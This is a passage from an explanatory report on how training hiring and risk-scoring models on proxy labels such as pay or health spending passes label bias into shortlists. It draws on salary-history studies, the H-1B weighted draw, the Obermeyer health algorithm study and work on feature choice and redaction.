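A higher past salary raises the employer's estimate of v, which makes a callback more attractive, but it also raises the estimate of o, which makes the applicant harder to hire. If an applicant discloses a salary $10,000 higher, then at the rates above, v rises by $6,500 and the offer s by $6,800, so the employer's margin, v − s, shrinks by $300. The expected competing offer rises by $7,700, more than s does, so the applicant is also less likely to accept, and both terms on the left fall.

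The male premium was especially poor value for its price. Each $10,000 of it cut the employer's margin by about $700. (The text of the 2021 paper gives $7,000, but its estimates imply $700, and the average margin was only about $6,100.) Each $10,000 also lowered the chance of a callback by 5 percentage points, though this estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

The callback results are weaker than the offer results. Across all 2,048 applications, the drop was only about 1 point per $10,000 and could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose the $70,000 threshold after trying several cut-offs, which makes it easier to find a pattern that isn't there. They also note that they told recruiters in the instructions that the company's engineers earned between $70,000 and $120,000, which may have produced the threshold at $70,000.

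Recruiters' incentives give some reason to believe the general pattern. In their 2023 draft, Agan and colleagues quote Laurie Ruettimann, a human resources consultant, who recalled that a recruiter who hired someone for $85,000 when the top of the range was $130,000 might get the difference as a bonus. A recruiter paid this way will see a high salary history partly as a sign that the candidate will be expensive to hire.

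The lift company's model treats price the other way round, scoring applicants higher when it predicts a higher salary. If two applicants would do equally good work but one would cost $8,000 more, the model gives a higher score to the more expensive one.

But employers do not always avoid expensive applicants. Barach and Horton (2021) ran a field experiment in an online labour market in which some employers could not see applicants' past wages. These employers looked at more applicants, examined them more closely, and hired people whose past wages were 13% lower. Employers who could see past wages must therefore have favoured better-paid workers, perhaps because they took pay as a quick sign of quality. The model of Agan and colleagues allows for both results. The best-paid applicants are the best bargains if their estimated value rises faster with past pay than competing offers do, as may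 be true of star athletes in leagues that cap salaries. If competing offers rise faster, lower-paid applicants are better bargains. The software recruiters behaved as if competing offers rose faster.

### What happens when employers cannot ask

A salary-history ban is a law that forbids employers to ask applicants about past pay. Massachusetts passed the first one in the United States in August 2016, and about 20 states had followed by 2021. The bans aim to stop an unfairly low salary in one job from setting the salary in the next. Applicants may still volunteer the figure, and employers may then use it in most places, but not in California. Some bans allow employers to ask after making an initial offer.

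Agan and colleagues used their experiment to simulate both versions. Because the applicants were fictitious, the researchers used their survey of workers to estimate how real applicants would behave. About 52% of workers said they would disclose their salary only if asked, 28% would disclose it without being asked, and 19% would not disclose it even if asked. The researchers then gave more weight to the evaluations in which an applicant behaved as similar people in the survey said they would.

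| | No ban | Partial ban | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's average offer as a share of men's | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Change in men's average offer | – | −$6,159 | −$8,299 |
| Change in women's average offer | – | −$3,858 | −$1,447 |

The figures cover applicants whom recruiters would call back. A full ban nearly closed the gap in offers by reducing men's offers. Women's offers also fell, by $1,447, but that is small enough to be chance. Callbacks did not change, and recruiters recommended 64% of women and 63% of men with or without a ban, even though disclosure hurt some applicants' chances. This is because many of the applicants with the most to gain from not disclosing would act the same way under a ban. Disclosure lowered the callback rate of these applicants, well-paid men at high-paying firms, by 15 points, but only 43% of them would change their behaviour. The rest would disclose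 regardless or already refuse.

Real bans seem to have helped workers more than the simulated one did. Bessen, Denk and Meng compared changes in pay in states that passed bans with changes elsewhere. After a ban, employers advertised wages more often, and people who changed jobs earned more, with gains of 6.4% for women and 7.6% for non-white workers. The simulation left out the extra advertising because it changed only whether the employer asked about salary. It also covered just one occupation and one invented company, so the evidence from real bans deserves more weight where the two conflict.

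If the estimates by Bessen and colleagues are right, women who changed jobs after a ban on interview questions about past pay received about 6% more than they would have for similar work before it. Since the ban did not make them better at their jobs, a model trained on the earlier salaries as a measure of performance would have undervalued them by about 6%.

A salary-history ban is less effective when applicants volunteer their pay. If well-paid people keep mentioning their salaries, an employer can infer that those who stay silent probably have low ones. Cowgill, Agan and Gee (2024) studied this problem in *The Gender Disclosure Gap* by surveying American workers in 2019 and 2021, and concluded that bans unravel when men volunteer their income.

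A ban also deals only with pay as a feature. If the lift company stopped asking applicants about their salaries, its model would still rank them by predicted pay, because it was trained on salaries from the company's own payroll.

### Visas weighted by pay

The United States now uses pay to choose among foreign workers. The H-1B visa lets employers hire foreign professionals in skilled occupations, up to an annual cap. When registrations exceeded the cap, the immigration agency used to hold a random draw that gave each worker an equal chance. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners Seeking To File Cap-Subject H-1B* (2025), a final rule of December 29, 2025, replaces this with a weighted draw. According to National Law Review's *DHS Finalizes Weighted H 1B Selection System for FY 2027 Registration Season* (2026), the rule takes effect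 on February 27, 2026, and first applies to visas for fiscal year 2027.

The new H-1B selection system gives a worker more entries in the draw if the job offer is at a higher wage level (summarized by the law firm Faegre Drinker in *Department of Homeland Security Weighted Selection Process for H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions*). Someone with four entries has up to four times the chance of someone with one. An earlier rule, the Department of Homeland Security's *Modification of Registration Requirement for Petitioners Seeking To File Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2021), would have gone further by generally selecting the highest wage levels first.

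The Department of Homeland Security (2025) says it aims to favour "higher-skilled and higher-paid" workers while keeping visas available at every wage level. In a passage that Faegre Drinker quotes, the department adds that it wants to encourage employers to offer higher wages or seek people with higher skills, which it treats as "commensurate with higher wage levels". The department thus uses pay as a proxy for skill, much as a developer does when training a hiring model on pay.

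Using wage level instead of salary removes two of the largest errors. A wage level compares an offer with pay in the same occupation and area, according to *DHS Final Rule on the Weighted H-1B Cap Selection System*, a guide from the immigration services company Envoy Global. A programmer offered $130,000 in San Francisco could therefore be at a lower level than one offered $100,000 in a small town. If the department had ranked people by salary alone, it would have favoured anyone going to an expensive city or a well-paid profession.

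Several other errors remain. An excellent engineer whose employer pays everyone 10% below the going rate will tend to have fewer entries than a mediocre engineer at a generous employer. Even recent graduates who are unusually good for their age will usually have fewer entries than people with long experience. Entry-level workers can still win a visa under the rule, but their odds are worse. If an employer offers a woman less than an equally skilled man, the lower offer may also reduce her chance of getting the visa.

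In the rule's defense, a job offer is probably more informative than last year's salary somewhere else, because the employer has assessed this particular worker and would be reluctant to promise real money to someone it thought was poor. But the offer reflects the worker's value to that employer and what that employer needs to pay, and the software recruiters showed how far pay can diverge from perceived quality.

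The department's two aims also conflict to some extent. Suppose an employer adds $15,000 to an offer to move a worker up a level. The wage has risen, as the department hoped, but the worker is no more skilled. If many employers do this, wage level will become a worse measure of skill. Employers also have a reason to choose the occupational code carefully, since it determines whose pay the offer is compared with. The proposal drew 2,731 public comments, by Envoy Global's count, and the department adopted it without changes.

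### Later earnings as a test of admissions

A college with access to tax or survey data on what its graduates earn could use pay to judge its admission criteria. If students it admitted mainly for high test scores earn an average of $90,000 at age 33, and those it admitted mainly for athletic talent earn an average of $80,000, it might give test scores more weight.

Unlike a hiring model, such a test compares the averages of large groups, so chance differences in pay mostly cancel out, but differences in occupation do not. If the athletes more often became schoolteachers, the college would be penalizing them for their choice of career, however well they taught. Family connections could have the opposite effect by getting some graduates well-paid jobs that they would not have won on ability. A college that wants its graduates to earn as much as possible could accept these results, but one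 that hopes to produce good teachers would need to find out who teaches well, which is as hard to measure as the work of a lift technician.

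## How an error in the label becomes an error in the shortlist

Pay at the lift company can differ from performance because of a generous branch, a union scale or a lucky bonus. Some of these errors change who gets an interview, while others mostly cancel out. To separate them, write a technician's pay as

Y′ = Y + b(group) + e

Y is performance, on the same scale as pay. The offset b(group) is the simplest form of label bias, a fixed amount for everyone in a group, and e is random label error, which averages zero.

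Most of the examples below use two groups of equal size, A and B. Performance has the same distribution in both groups, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of people fall between −1 and 1. On average, pay is right for group A and 0.4 too low for group B.

### Which errors a model learns

The lift company's model minimises squared misses, so with enough data each score settles at the average pay of people with the same features, X. That average has three parts:

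score(X) = average Y given X + average b given X + average e given X

The last part is zero. Suppose three technicians with matching résumés perform equally well, and luck has changed their pay by +$5,000, −$2,000 and −$3,000. These errors average to zero, so they don't affect the model, which learns the average label.

Random error in pay means the model needs more data to learn from. Suppose résumés explain a quarter of the variation in performance, and the random error in pay varies as much as performance does. The variation that the model can't explain rises from 0.75 to 1.75 times the variation in performance, so the company needs about 2.3 times as many technicians in its files to estimate the scores equally well. The model will also look worse in testing than it is, because it can explain only an eighth of the variation in pay, compared with a quarter of the variation in performance.

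The offset does not cancel, because it pushes every label in group B the same way. A model that has group membership as an input will score members of B 0.4 too low. Deleting that input helps less than one might hope. Since b is −0.4 for group B and 0 for group A,

average b given X = −0.4 × share of people with features X who belong to B

Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in the north of the city, and the rest live in the south. Then 80% of northern applicants belong to B, and a model given only the postcode lowers every northern score by 0.32 and every southern score by 0.08. Group B loses 0.27 on average and group A loses 0.13, a gap of 0.14, which is 36% of the original offset. In general, this percentage equals the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain. If the features were unrelated to group membership, everyone would lose 0.2 and the ranking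 would stay the same.

The error also harms some people in group A. The company never underpaid group A, but an applicant from A who lives in the north still loses 0.32, while an applicant from B who lives in the south loses only 0.08.

A model that lowers the scores of technicians in the north will do better in testing than one that doesn't, because the pay of held-out technicians contains the same offset.

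### Hiring the top 10% by pay

To see what the offset does to a shortlist, suppose the lift company knows exactly what each of its 1,000 applicants would earn, as in the Oracle Test, and hires the 100 who would earn the most. Performance and random error each have a standard deviation of 1, so pay has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, within each group.

The company uses one cut-off, c, for everybody. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the cut-off has to satisfy

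½ × [1 − Φ(c/√2)] + ½ × [1 − Φ((c + 0.4)/√2)] = 0.10

The solution is c = 1.63. The company hires 12.4% of group A and 7.6% of group B, or about 62 people from A and 38 from B. The selection-rate ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher one, is 0.61. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

People hired from B perform better on average than people hired from A, at 1.33 compared with 1.17. Half of the variation in pay is random error, so someone from A with pay of 2 has an expected performance of 1. Someone from B with the same pay would have been paid 2.4 without the offset, so their expected performance is 1.2. The gap is 0.2 at every level of pay.

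Yet the offset barely lowers the average performance of the company's hires, which is 1.23 with the offset and 1.24 without it. The offset changes only about 12 of the 100 hires, and everyone affected is near the cut-off. The 12 from A who are hired because of it average 0.86, and the 12 from B whom they displace would have averaged 0.96. A difference of 0.10 in 12 of the 100 jobs lowers the overall average by 0.012.

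Random error lowers the average performance of hires far more than the offset does. If pay measured performance perfectly, the top 100 would average 1.75, so the noise lowers the average by 0.51, about 40 times the effect of the offset. An employer who tracked only the average quality of its hires would have good reason to reduce the noise and little reason to look for the offset, even though the offset determines who gets about one job in eight.

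The employer could instead compare the two groups of hires, but it would have trouble detecting the difference even with perfect performance records. The gap of 0.17 between the groups of 62 and 38 people is about as large as its standard error, so in any one year it could easily be due to chance.

The damage to group B grows as the company becomes more selective, while the loss of quality stays small.

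| Share hired | From A | From B | Selection-rate ratio | Average performance without the offset | Average performance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 12.4% | 7.6% | 0.61 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 0.56 | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.47 | 1.88 | 1.87 |

These figures assume a stronger link between pay and performance than personnel records suggest. If pay reflects performance and noise equally, its correlation with performance is 0.71, but in the records of six firms, the correlation between pay and supervisors' ratings ranged from 0.10 to 0.40. Suppose instead that the correlation is 0.30 and the offset is the same fraction of the spread of pay as before. The company still hires 12.4% of A and 7.6% of B, since those rates depend only on pay. But the average performance of its hires is now 0.52 with the offset and 0.53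 without it, and hires from B outperform those from A by just 0.07.

### Why a trained model can make the offset matter more

A real model has to predict pay from a résumé, which averages away the random error but keeps some or all of the offset. The model's scores also vary much less than pay does, so a smaller offset can move just as many people across the cut-off.

In the city with a north and a south, suppose the rest of the résumé explains a quarter of the variation in performance and is unrelated to group. Apart from the postcode penalty, scores then have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 1.41 for pay. If the company hires the top 10% by score, it hires 14.0% of southern applicants and 6.0% of northern ones, which is 12.4% of group A and 7.6% of group B. These are the same group rates as when it ranked people by their exact pay, even though only 36% of the offset reached the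 scores.

If the features identified each person's group perfectly, the company would hire 16.3% of A and 3.7% of B, a ratio of 0.23. Selecting applicants with a model trained on pay can therefore disadvantage a group more than picking the best-paid applicants would.

This assumes that the offset b is the same for everyone in a group. Real offsets vary within a group, as the Danish figures for mothers and women without children showed. The same algebra applies if b depends on finer categories, such as being a childless woman of 28. A résumé with a graduation date and an unbroken work history may reveal those categories fairly well.

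### When pay is noisier for one group

Pay can also be a less precise measure for one group than for another without being too high or too low on average. This could happen if one group works mostly on commission, which depends heavily on luck, and the other is on fixed salary scales. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, worked out what this does to selection. They assume that quality follows the same bell curve in both groups and that the employer sees

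estimated quality = true quality + random error

where the random error has a larger spread in one group. They first consider an employer that ranks everyone by the estimate and ignores group.

Suppose performance has a standard deviation of 1, as before, and the random error in pay has a standard deviation of 2 for the commission group and 1 for the salaried group. If the company hires the best-paid 10% of applicants, it takes 15.0% of the commission group and 5.0% of the salaried group. Very good and very bad luck are both more common on commission, so more of that group appear to be top performers and more appear to be poor ones. If the company instead hired the best-paid 90%, it would take 85% of the commission group and 95% of the salaried group. If it hired the best-paid 50%, the two rates would be equal.

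An employer that knew how noisy each group's pay was could do better by discounting the noisier figures. With average performance set at 0, the formula is

expected performance = pay × (variance of performance) / (variance of performance + variance of error)

Variance is the standard deviation squared, so the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, for the commission group and 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, for the salaried group. Someone with pay of 3 has an expected performance of 0.6 if they work on commission and 1.5 if they are on a salary. Ranking by expected performance reverses the result, and the salaried group gets most of the jobs.

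| How the company picks 10% | From commission group | From salaried group | Average performance of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pay | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.89 |
| Equal rates from each group | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.01 |
| Highest expected performance | 5.0% | 15.0% | 1.05 |

Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, can raise or lower the quality of the people an employer selects, depending on how the employer would otherwise rank candidates. Emelianov and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, demographic parity always raises quality compared with ranking by the raw estimate, except when the employer selects exactly half the candidates, where it makes no difference. The gain comes from replacing candidates whose estimates were high by luck with better ones. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) analyses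 an employer that ranks by expected quality, and finds that equal rates can only lower quality for that employer. Edmund Phelps had earlier used a similar model to explain racial differences in wages.

Hiring usually has two stages, a shortlist and then an interview. If interviews reveal true quality, shortlisting both groups at equal rates still improves the quality of hires when the shortlist is not much longer than the list of hires, or when it includes more than half of the applicants. For shortlists between those lengths, equal rates can lower quality slightly. In simulations by Emelianov and colleagues, the loss was never more than 2%, while the gain reached 40% when the two groups' noise was very unequal. The results weaken a little when quality is skewed, as income is, with a few people far ahead of the rest. Equal rates then sometimes reduced quality, by up to 0.1%.

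Which of these cases applies depends on the company's method. An employer that looks at applicants' actual salaries is close to the first row of the table. One that uses a trained model is closer to the last, because random error in the labels averages out and the scores depend on how much the features reveal. If résumés are less informative about one group, and the model can tell the groups apart, that group's scores will bunch around the average and few of its members will clear a strict cut-off. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) shows that when candidates can choose how much effort to make, ranking by expected quality is no longer the employer's best policy.

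Unequal noise and an offset can also mask each other's effects on selection rates. Suppose the commission group is also underpaid by 0.4. The company would still hire 13.1% of that group and 6.9% of the salaried group, so anyone who checked only selection rates would conclude that the company favours the commission group, even though it underpays them.

### Health spending as a stand-in for medical need

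No hiring study has had pay data, the software's scores and a trustworthy measure of performance for everyone the software ranked. The closest case comes from health care. American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who needs one. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

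Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had access to its inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later health, which is rare for outside researchers. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider enrolling them if they scored above the 55th.

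Here, medical need is the target outcome and cost is the proxy label. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score, which is like comparing people from A and B with the same pay. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

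The algorithm predicted costs accurately. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, and the two groups' costs were also close at other scores. But costs understated how sick Black patients were. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, and the gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include mistrust, discrimination and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance. The $1,801 gap is the health-care equivalent of the offset b.

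This offset would have been hard to spot in the raw data, because average costs and selection rates were both higher for Black patients and so gave no sign that the algorithm put them at a disadvantage. Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, so they cost more overall ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540). They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically put forward, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients.

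### What changed when the researchers changed the label

To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, again without race. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

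| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models performed similarly by the usual measures, and each was reasonably good at finding patients with the outcomes the other two were trained to predict. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest. A team that compared the models only on accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

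The study's better-known estimate is that the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if there were no racial gap in health at a given score. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the increase to predicting illness instead of cost, but no model in the study produced it. The relabelling experiment raised the share from 14.1% to 26.7%.

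Doctors corrected little of the error, although they could see patients' records and were free to disagree with the score, much as a recruiter can disagree with a ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

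The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same model but replaced the label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

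### Later work on the health data

Later studies have mostly supported the finding but complicated the explanation. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same kind of racial bias in models trained to predict high spending in a nationally representative American survey. The original patient records are confidential, but Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version that imitates their statistical patterns. Other researchers have used it to study related questions, including the choice of features in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023).

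In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic data to locate the errors. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient would have. On average it was almost exactly right, predicting 1.35 conditions when patients had 1.36. But it underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. They then trained two models that differed only in their label. This gap was 0.13 for the model trained on health and 0.47 larger for the model trained on cost.

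They also divided patients into groups with similar medical histories and found two sources of the racial gap. First, the converted score underestimated illness among the sickest patients of both races, and 49% of Black patients' records were in the sickest group, compared with 33% of White patients'. Second, within that group, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. A better estimate for very sick patients in general would reduce the first part of the gap but not the second.

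Modenesi and colleagues also found that their cost model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, an error the original study had not looked for. The health model did not have this problem. One label can therefore be too low for one group and too high for another. These results come from synthetic data, so the size of the errors may differ for real patients.

Obermeyer and co-authors later wrote in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that a model whose target is a biased proxy "will be biased regardless of the input variables you include" (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). The algebra above allows one exception, because features that revealed nothing about group would leave the ranking unharmed, but such features are rare in practice. The health algorithm even had past costs among its inputs, so the lower spending on Black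 patients affected both its inputs and its target. An employer that used applicants' previous salaries to predict their future pay would repeat this problem.

### How much of this applies to pay

The mechanism applies directly to pay, although *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* describes it for proxy labels in general and demonstrates it with synthetic health-insurance data. The experiment with three labels is also relevant to employers because labels that score about the same on the usual measures of accuracy can lead to very different shortlists.

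The size and direction of the health-care gap do not apply to hiring. An employer cannot use lower spending on Black patients to estimate how far pay understates any group's work, and the Danish figures showed that even the direction of the error can differ between jobs.

Pay is probably also a noisier proxy than health spending. Sick people generally receive more care, so illness and cost are strongly related, while pay and ratings inside firms are not. Cost also mattered in itself to the health programmes, which aimed partly to save money, whereas a lift company has no similar reason to want applicants who will earn a lot.

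The biggest difference is that the researchers could check the hospital's medical records for everyone with a score, including patients the programme never enrolled. The records include only diagnosed conditions, so people who see doctors less often may have unrecorded illnesses. If so, the true racial gap was larger than the measured one. The records were still closer to the target than cost was. The lift company has no such second measure, so it can't switch to a better label, as the manufacturer did.

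*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for cases where nobody can observe the target. The builder checks whether a score predicts acceptable stand-ins for success better than it predicts something it should not measure, such as gender. If it does not, the builder should reconsider the whole task. In an admissions example, an algorithm passed this test for gender, but the test could not establish the same for race. The lift company could run the test with outcomes such as passing probation, but it would catch only severe failures. In the example of 1,000 applicants, pay has a correlation of about 0.7 with performance and 0.14 with group membership, so pay would pass easily, even though group B would lose about 12 of the 50 jobs it would otherwise have had.

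## Why more information about applicants can make predictions worse

People who build prediction models tend to use every piece of information they can get, because informative features improve the predictions and training gives uninformative ones a weight close to zero. With plenty of data, this reasoning is correct for a model trained on the target outcome. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved a strong version of it in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. They considered a college or employer that simplifies its scores by ignoring some features and giving the same average score to everyone who matches on the rest. If one group is disadvantaged, meaning that fewer of its members have the features of top applicants, then there is a more complex score that selects better applicants and also more applicants from that group.

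Their proof assumes that the scores come from applicants' true qualifications. When a model is trained on pay instead, extra features will help it predict pay but can make it worse at predicting performance.

### When to leave a feature out

Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel worked out when this happens in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, published in 2024. They compare two models trained on the same proxy label, Y′. The simple model uses the features X, and the complex model also uses an extra feature, Z. With enough data, the scores are

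simple score = average Y′ given X

complex score = average Y′ given X and Z

If we judge both models by their average squared miss on the target outcome, Y, then

complex model's error − simple model's error = V − 2C

V is the variance of the complex score among people with the same X, so it measures how much Z changes the scores. It also equals the improvement in predicting the proxy label. C is the covariance between the complex score and the target outcome, Y, among people with the same X. It is positive if Z tends to move scores in the same direction as Y, and negative if Z tends to move them in the opposite direction.

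V is never negative, so if C is zero or negative, adding Z makes the model worse at predicting the target, unless Z leaves every score unchanged. In models where each unit of Z changes the score by a fixed amount, Z is therefore better left out if, among people who are alike on the other features, a higher Z goes with higher pay and lower performance, or with lower pay and higher performance.

Some features make predictions worse even though they correctly indicate which applicants would perform better. Suppose technicians with a certain certificate do work worth $2,000 more per year than that of otherwise similar technicians, but the company pays them $5,000 more. A model underestimates the difference in performance by $2,000 if it ignores the certificate and overestimates it by $3,000 if it uses the certificate. In general, such a feature helps only if the difference in pay has the same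 sign as the difference in performance and is less than twice as large.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label contains only random error, extra features either improve the predictions or leave them unchanged.

The lift company could use its payroll to estimate how much more it pays certificate holders, but not how much better they work. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target outcome for a small sample, or checking whether the same features would be chosen under a range of plausible assumptions.

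### Arrests, neighbourhoods and health costs

American judges often use risk scores when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. The judge wants to know about future crimes, but the models learn from arrests. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, and one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer crimes to be arrested three times there, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes and will probably commit fewer in future. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still nearby. A model that uses neighbourhood will give the higher risk score to the person who is less likely to offend.

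Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated this with a model in which policing and criminal behaviour both lead to arrests. When neighbourhood had no effect on behaviour, its covariance among people with the same arrest record was 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future crime. Adding neighbourhood improved predictions of arrests but worsened predictions of crime. With their settings, the formula above implies that adding neighbourhood worsens predictions of crime unless neighbourhood affects behaviour almost as strongly as it directly affects arrests.

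The researchers then used 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. One model used age and the number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows how many crimes these people went on to commit, so the researchers simulated the numbers under different assumptions. Adding location made the predictions worse if people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and number of past arrests, and better if they offended sufficiently more. The test cannot show which is true in that county.

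Health data allow a more direct test, because they include both costs and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future medical costs, using the synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The simple model had 128 predictors, all about the patient's current health. The complex one had 22 more, including past costs, race, sex and age. The researchers then took the patients each model ranked highest and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simple model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, up to about 20,000 places. It also selected more Black patients. The researchers removed the 22 extra predictors together, so we cannot tell which of them made the complex model worse.

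### Past salary and regional pay

A made-up example shows how the same thing could happen with pay. The lift company asks applicants for their last salary and looks up the average pay of technicians in their region. It would employ each applicant in that same region at local rates. Average skill is the same in every region, and each technician's pay is the regional average plus an amount for skill and an amount for luck. Skill and luck vary equally, so on average half of the gap between a technician's pay and the regional average reflects skill.

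Carla and Dev both earned $60,000 last year. The average is $50,000 in Carla's region and $70,000 in Dev's. Carla earned $10,000 more than her region's average, so we should expect her work to be worth $5,000 more than the average technician's. Dev earned $10,000 less than his region's average, so we should expect his work to be worth $5,000 less than the average technician's.

A model trained on pay uses the same facts well but ranks the two applicants in the opposite order. It predicts that Carla will earn $55,000 (her regional average plus $5,000) and that Dev will earn $65,000 (his regional average minus $5,000). Without the regional figure, it would predict $60,000 for both, so adding it puts Dev, the weaker applicant, $10,000 ahead.

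Suppose that regional averages, skill and luck each follow a bell curve across the applicant pool, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and that the company hires the top 10%.

| Basis for the score | Correlation with future pay | Correlation with performance | Performance of hires above the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past salary, trained on pay | 0.67 | 0.58 | $10,100 |
| Past salary and regional pay, trained on pay | 0.71 | 0.41 | $7,200 |
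| Past salary minus regional pay | 0.41 | 0.71 | $12,400 |

Employers can use regional pay to find the best hires by subtracting it from applicants' past salaries. But a model trained to predict pay will add it instead, and a builder who tests its predictions against pay will see an improvement.

The example assumes that skill is the same everywhere. If good technicians move to regions that pay well, part of the regional difference in pay reflects skill, and the region becomes a better guide to performance. With the figures used here, skill must account for more than three-quarters of the difference in average pay between regions before adding the region helps a model trained on pay.

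### Admissions scores with a known bias

Hiring software increasingly works from whole documents, often by converting the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the text contains. An embedding captures almost everything in a document, whether or not it is relevant to the job.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested how more information about applicants affects predictions when the label is biased. They used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle. Each application included a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17.

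The researchers treated these scores as the truth and added a bias of known size. They raised each man's score by a random amount that averaged b points, and lowered each woman's by a random amount with the same average. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the largest bias put men 5 points further ahead on average. They then trained models, without gender as an input, to predict the biased scores from about 1,000 numbers, most of them from text embeddings.

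The embeddings revealed gender anyway. A model trained to identify it had an AUC of 99.6%, which means that, given a random man's application and a random woman's, it would correctly tell which was which 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To measure the bias in the scoring models, Isley and colleagues used a language model to write a male and a female version of each application. It changed names, pronouns and other cues, such as "waitress" or membership of a sorority, and left the qualifications alone. For a label with this kind of bias, they proved that

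male version's lead = lead with unbiased labels + 2b × change in the probability of being a man

The last term is how much more likely an applicant seems to be a man when the application is in its male version. Here it was 91 percentage points. With unbiased labels, the male versions' lead was −0.67 points, so the model slightly favoured the female versions. At the largest bias, the formula gives male versions a lead of about 3.9 points (−0.67 + 5 × 0.912).

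The researchers also found that if the programme admitted the top fifth by predicted score, women's share of those admitted would fall steeply as the bias grew, and would be effectively zero when b reached 2.5. The average true score of those admitted would fall too, because less qualified men would replace better qualified women.

### Trying to remove gender from the inputs

If a model passes on label bias because its inputs reveal gender, making them reveal less may help. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia et al., 2025) found some support for this by training models on several datasets after deliberately mislabelling some positive cases in the disadvantaged group. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, and mislabelling 20% of women's positive cases widened the gap between men's and women's detection rates from 1 to 9 percentage points. Census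 employment data reveal race much less clearly, and with the same share of wrong labels, the gap was 5 points. Removing the features most closely related to group membership, one at a time, also reduced the harm.

Redaction means deleting or neutralising signs of gender before the text is given to the model. Isley and colleagues replaced names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they". This made the male and female versions of an application identical, so they had to receive the same score. But applications by real men and women still differed in content and style, and a model could identify the applicant's gender with an AUC of 81.2%.

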